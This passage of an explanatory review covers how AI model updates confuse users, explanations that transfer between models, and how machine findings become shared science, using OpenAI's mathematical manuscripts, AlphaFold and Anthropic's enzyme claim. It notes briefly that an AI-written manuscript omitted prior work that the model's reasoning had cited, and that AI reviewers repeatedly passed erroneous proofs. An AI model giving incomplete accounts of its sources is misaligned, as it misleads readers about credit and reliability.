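The incompatible update in the table scores 65/80 = 0.81. When the researchers retrained programs that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans on 25 times as much data, every program improved overall, but their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can raise the score by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. A small penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but a large one could reduce it a lot.

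Language models also get some answers wrong after an update that they got right before it, which researchers call negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, with more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. The rates were high for tasks such as summarising, where even a small drop in the score counted as a flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for ways to predict which correct answers an update would make wrong, and found none that worked in all cases.

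Users may not notice when an update changes an AI system. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), earlier studies found that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. Telling users about the update can help restore trust after a failure, but a doctor who is told only that the system was updated won't know to be careful with elderly patients. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't understand how an update has changed a system's reasoning, and argues that this slows their recovery from the disruption the update causes.

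### Carrying understanding to another system

People also carry expectations from one system to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which one program's poor performance makes people less willing to use unrelated programs. An explanation of one program can have a similar effect if a user assumes it also applies to another.

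Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, tried to make such transfer accurate by explaining how two programs differ. Their explanations give each fact about a case a weight, much like the bank's formula. For two programs that predict different things from the same facts, a multiplier converts each weight:

weight in program 2 = multiplier × weight in program 1.

In the example, program 1 predicts the risk of diabetes and program 2 the risk of heart disease. Body mass index has a multiplier of about 1, so it counts about equally in both. Age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease. Average blood sugar counts about a fifth as much for heart disease and in the opposite direction, so high blood sugar lowers the predicted heart risk. A user who reused the diabetes explanation would expect it to raise that risk. High blood sugar is bad for the heart, so she could learn from the multiplier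 how the program's explanation works but get the wrong idea about medicine.

The main experiment had 400 participants. The researchers assigned each one at random to disease risk or air pollution, so roughly half would have worked on each topic. Everyone saw explanations of program 1. For program 2, each participant got no explanation, program 1's weights, program 2's own weights, or program 1's weights with multipliers. They then estimated the programs' outputs in 20 cases.

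Participants given multipliers made the most accurate estimates for program 2 and best understood how the weights differed. The type of explanation had a clear overall effect on accuracy for air pollution (p = 0.0016), but for disease risk its effect depended on which of the two programs participants were judging. Participants did not find multipliers significantly easier to use than the other explanations, and some called the multipliers complex.

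In another experiment, with 222 people, the two programs predicted the same thing from partly different facts. For example, one used body mass index and the other used height and weight. Participants needed a grid of conversions instead of one multiplier per fact. The benefits were less consistent, especially for disease risk, and some people without a technical background couldn't follow the grid.

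Cases from the two programs came in random order, so the study mainly tested whether people can avoid confusing two related programs. It is less informative about someone who has used one program for years and then gets another. Wang and colleagues also scored accuracy against the output of the simplified explanation, as in a prediction test. Nobody had to decide when to overrule a program, so the results can't show whether multipliers would help a doctor and a program make better diagnoses together.

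The method needs closely related programs whose facts fit in a short table. Wang and colleagues say it doesn't currently extend to generative AI. So a programmer who switches coding agents gets no list of multipliers and has to learn from the new agent's mistakes which of her old habits still work.

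## Turning a machine's finding into shared scientific knowledge

A programmer who switches coding agents only has to learn how the new one behaves. Scientists need to know whether what a machine has found is true of the world, and they need it in a form that colleagues who have never used the machine can build on. A finding can be useful to them in three ways:

- People can check it, whether or not anyone knows why it is true.
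- People can use it as a rule, which means applying it to new cases and getting right answers.
- People understand the principle behind it, so they know why it holds and can reach results that the machine never produced.

Suppose a program reports that the first 1,000 odd numbers add up to 1,000,000. Anyone with a spreadsheet can check this. If the program reports that the first n odd numbers add up to n², people have a rule for every n. They understand the rule once they see that each odd number is an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next larger one. They can then try the same thing with cubes and find that the layers 1, 7, 19 and 37 add up to 4³ = 64, a result that was not in the program's output.

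A finding can be useful in one of these ways and not the others. Meta-DENDRAL, an early Stanford program that King describes, learned rules for working out a molecule's structure from measurements of its fragments. A chemist can apply such a rule without knowing why the molecule breaks where it does. Teaching chemists the rule could even meet Michie's standard for ultra-strong learning, which requires only that people perform better after the machine has taught them.

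### Ideas that people justify for themselves

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that scientists often don't need to understand the machine. He distinguishes how people arrive at an idea from how they justify it. A network that nobody understands does little harm if it only suggests an idea that people then justify by other means.

Knot theory provides a good example. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number from algebra, using measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. The network predicted it well, which suggested a connection that mathematicians hadn't known about. The researchers then measured how strongly the prediction responded to each input, and three inputs stood out. Mathematicians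 combined these into a new quantity, which they called the slope, and conjectured that

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂,

where volume is the volume of the space around the knot and c₁ and c₂ are constants. They found counterexamples to this, then proved a corrected version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³.

Here r is the injectivity radius, which is small when that space has a very narrow part. The proof doesn't mention the network, and mathematicians can follow and extend it, so they understand the principle.

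Duede's argument works well here because people took over early and did the rest themselves, but it is less helpful when they can't. Biologists use predicted protein structures because an experiment on every protein would take too long, so they need to know when the network is likely to be wrong, and the network's opacity matters again. In mathematics, a computer can supply the justification, but the resulting proof may be almost as hard to follow as the network that wrote it. People would then have good reason to believe a theorem but be unable to build on it. In October 2026, mathematicians suddenly had hundreds of cases where this might happen.

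### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

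They also report that 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", so readers check that the word doesn't appear in the proof. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs of ten results OpenAI had released in August contained no "sorry".

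If Lean's kernel accepts a proof without gaps or extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. A reader doesn't have to trust the author or read thousands of lines of code, but she does have to know that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never below zero, which is false for ordinary subtraction. Lean also checks only the formal proof, so the manuscript that people read may contain a mistake that the formal proof avoids.

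On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, has since had an AI system read 38 of the 372 families, chosen for the prominence of their problems. The survey lists 19 as having a Lean proof of a main result and rates 17 of those 19 formal statements as faithful. This is some reassurance, but the AI system made these judgements, and nobody ran the Lean files for the survey.

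Some of the most striking claims had no such proof when Xie looked:

| Claim | Lean proof of the main result |
|---|---|
| Some problems are hard to solve even approximately (the Unique Games Conjecture) | Yes |
| Colouring the plane so that points exactly 1 apart always differ takes at least six colours | Yes |
| Two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps | Yes |
| No program can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No |
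| A set in four-dimensional space that contains a line segment in every direction has full dimension (the Kakeya conjecture) | No |
| The Hodge conjecture holds for a special class of geometric objects, CM abelian varieties | No |

Formal proofs could be much scarcer in a specialist's own field. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

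### Mistakes in the manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, as OpenAI does, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

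We can't infer an error rate from these 17 manuscripts, because nobody had checked most of the others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a better indication. It describes a checking tool, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own reviewers had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

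Eleven preprints on central problems may not be typical of the rest, but the result is consistent with what Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects. He thinks most of the proofs will turn out to be correct or repairable and some will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is most worried about the majority that have no Lean proof.

Asking more AI systems to read a proof is a poor substitute for formal checking. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times and raised no objection. OSVerify then found a second error, which also invalidated the proof. Three favourable reviews provide little more assurance than one if the reviewers tend to overlook the same errors.

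Even a correct manuscript may be of little use to mathematicians. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the colleague would have rejected it immediately if a journal had sent it to him. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. But the quality varies. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at did better at citing other people's work.

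### Ideas that mathematicians could reuse

The claim about matrix multiplication shows that people may be able to check a result without being able to use it. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000. Ignoring any constant factor, n^2.25 would be less than 6 million. But the proof only establishes that sufficiently fast methods exist. Xie notes that it doesn't provide one, so nobody can use the theorem to multiply matrices faster.

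Xie looked for ideas that might be worth more than the theorems they are used to prove. For most families, the AI reader picked out up to three devices, traced each through the proof and compared it with earlier work. One of the clearest devices comes from a manuscript claiming that solutions of the relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations always stay smooth. These equations describe a cloud of charged particles that move at close to the speed of light in the electromagnetic field they create.

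To prove this, one has to rule out that a particle gains unlimited momentum in a finite time. The obvious approach is to limit the force on the particle at every instant. The manuscript instead limits the net push over a short interval, in which pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. It follows that a particle with momentum P needs a time of at least c / log P to double it, where c is a constant. If the momentum starts at 2, the nth doubling starts at 2ⁿ and takes at least

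c / log(2ⁿ) = (c / log 2) × 1/n.

The total time for all the doublings is therefore at least a constant times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. This sum grows without limit, so the momentum can't become infinite in finite time. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many could fit into a finite time, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … equals 2.

This argument is short enough for people to remember and try on other equations. Xie also reports one attempt to reuse a device. A manuscript on circuits, networks of simple logical operations, proves that a certain function needs unusually many gates if the circuit has only three layers. It does so by rewriting complicated formulas as weighted sums of simpler ones. Xie combined this lemma with older techniques and claims that, for every fixed number of layers D ≥ 3, the same function on n inputs needs at least

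2^(k × (n log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1)))

gates when n is large, where k is a constant that depends on D. If this is right, someone has taken an idea out of a machine's proof and obtained a theorem that wasn't there. The proof is due to appear in a separate paper.

Only one claimed extension had come from the 38 prominent families, although Xie was writing within weeks of the release. Xie also found no new theory on the scale of the major ones that mathematicians have built. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports an earlier example, in which an AI-generated disproof from May 2026 had inspired further work by August. The disproved conjecture was about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane.

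It also isn't always clear that the ideas are the machine's. The argument about momentum is related to earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, but the manuscript never cites it. A mathematician who reads only the manuscript would give the model too much credit and miss a paper that might explain the idea better.

### Whether complexity prevents understanding

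A proof settles whether a mathematical result is true, but a model of proteins or patients can be wrong about the world however carefully people inspect it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent, which she calls link uncertainty, matters more than the model's complexity.

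She compares two equally opaque networks. One recognises skin cancer in photographs, and doctors have plenty of independent evidence that the look of a mole is related to the disease. The other is meant to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. There is no comparable evidence that facial appearance is related to sexual orientation, and the network may be responding to grooming or to how people photograph themselves. So only the first network can help people understand something about its subject.

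Sullivan is surely right that weak evidence is a serious limit, but strong evidence may not be enough. A network can predict a phenomenon extremely well in repeated tests and still leave people unable to say why the phenomenon occurs. And because several accounts of the same network can fit its behaviour equally well, evidence that its predictions are right doesn't show which account is right. She could answer that understanding comes in degrees and that reliable predictions already provide some. That is fair, but people who want more understanding still have to overcome the network's complexity.

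### Features from models of proteins and DNA

Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as other language models learn from text. At MIT, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features in one such model, ESM2. Their PNAS paper, *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, reports that many features correspond closely to terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes and proteins do. In descriptions of the features, Anthropic's Claude also linked some to particular protein families and to functions such as the sense of smell.

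The researchers compared the features with labels that biologists had already assigned. That is the right way to find out whether the features mean anything, but it can only confirm what people already know. People can check that ESM2 represents certain protein families, but they haven't learned anything new about those families from it. New biology would be more likely to turn up among the features that match no label, though those could equally be noise. To find out whether such a feature is meaningful, someone would have to use it to predict what an unstudied protein does and test the prediction in a laboratory.

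*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) describes a feature of the protein model ESM2 that usually marked a short sequence called a Nudix box. The feature also responded to a protein whose database entry didn't list one. A second database did list it, so the feature could help fill gaps in the first, though somebody had already made this particular discovery.

In January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente claimed a new finding about Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on DNA, including the fragments that dying cells release into the blood, and used it to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from others. The researchers examined what the model relied on and found that the lengths of the fragments were important. They built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths and reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients.

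This would give doctors a rule they could use without the network. Sullivan's question is also the right one to ask here. Fragment lengths depend on how enzymes cut DNA in dying cells, so a connection with a brain disease is plausible. But they can also depend on how a clinic stores and processes its blood samples. If samples from patients and healthy volunteers were handled differently, a classifier could succeed without detecting the disease. An independent team should therefore test the simple classifier on new patients and healthy volunteers, handling all samples identically and without knowing who is ill. Until then, fragment length is a promising candidate for a rule, and nobody has shown why Alzheimer's disease would change these lengths.

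### What people have learned from AlphaFold

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good example of a machine whose results people use without learning to do what it does. King notes that its public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. A biologist can look up a protein and plan an experiment around its shape. If the program disappeared, she would still have the database but couldn't predict a new protein's shape herself. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaFold with the programs that changed how people play Go.

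The contrast is a little unfair, because Go players have to choose their own moves, while biologists have no reason to predict structures by hand. They want to know what proteins do, and AlphaFold has helped with that. Deneke and colleagues (2024), in *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, used it to search for proteins that work together on the surface of sperm. It predicted that the protein Tmem81 joins two others already known to be essential for fertilisation. Experiments supported this, and male fish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile. Biologists now understand better how sperm and egg attach to each other, and they can use this knowledge without AlphaFold. This fits Duede's description, because the hypothesis came from the network and laboratory work justified it.

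There is also some evidence that the network contains a principle people could learn. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) gave AlphaFold candidate structures without the related sequences from other species that it normally relies on, and it could still tell good structures from bad ones. They suggest that it has learned an approximation of the energy that determines how a protein folds. But people can't yet understand an approximation spread over millions of weights. So AlphaFold has provided a very useful rule for predicting shapes and helped people understand how some proteins work, but it has added much less to their understanding of folding itself. This also makes AlphaFold a problem for Sullivan's view, because few networks have better evidence connecting them to the world.

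### Who discovered the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and found a promising candidate after about 21 hours. The gene for one unusual enzyme was next to a repeating pattern of DNA, somewhat like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic named the new system ART.

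Anyone with the same databases can already check this finding by looking for the pattern, but nobody can yet use ART as a tool or explain how it works. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's researchers don't know what the sequences do, and that outside scientists called the results early and incremental.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing. They had used Claude for the last three of those years and had shared key findings with it. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre is concerned that Anthropic may have used this information to train later versions. Anthropic replied that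 it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and claims only to have discovered the pattern beside it. There is no established evidence that Mestre's work reached the model.

Duede's distinction is useful here because where the idea came from makes no difference to whether the pattern exists. But it does affect who deserves credit and what the episode shows about Claude, which Anthropic had described as working with only high-level direction. It also affects how much the two findings support each other. They count as two independent searches reaching the same conclusion about what is worth studying only if Mestre's conversations had not influenced the model.

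Such disputes are much easier to settle when the earlier work is public. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, quickly pointed out that the solutions were already in the literature and that he had missed them, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. After OpenAI released its ten results in August 2026, Scientific American reported that experts had found uncited earlier ideas in two of the most exciting ones, which they could do by comparing published papers.

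Mestre's findings were unpublished, so that kind of comparison isn't possible. He can use dated drafts and conversation records to show what he knew and what he told Claude, but not what Anthropic did with it. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted wants companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result. That would help in biology too, particularly since Anthropic didn't publish its exact prompts, but it wouldn't reveal the training data. An outside examiner could search that data for Mestre's sequences and terms. The examiner could also repeat the database search with a model whose training ended before he first discussed the system with Claude. If the older model also picked out ART, his conversations could not have been the source.
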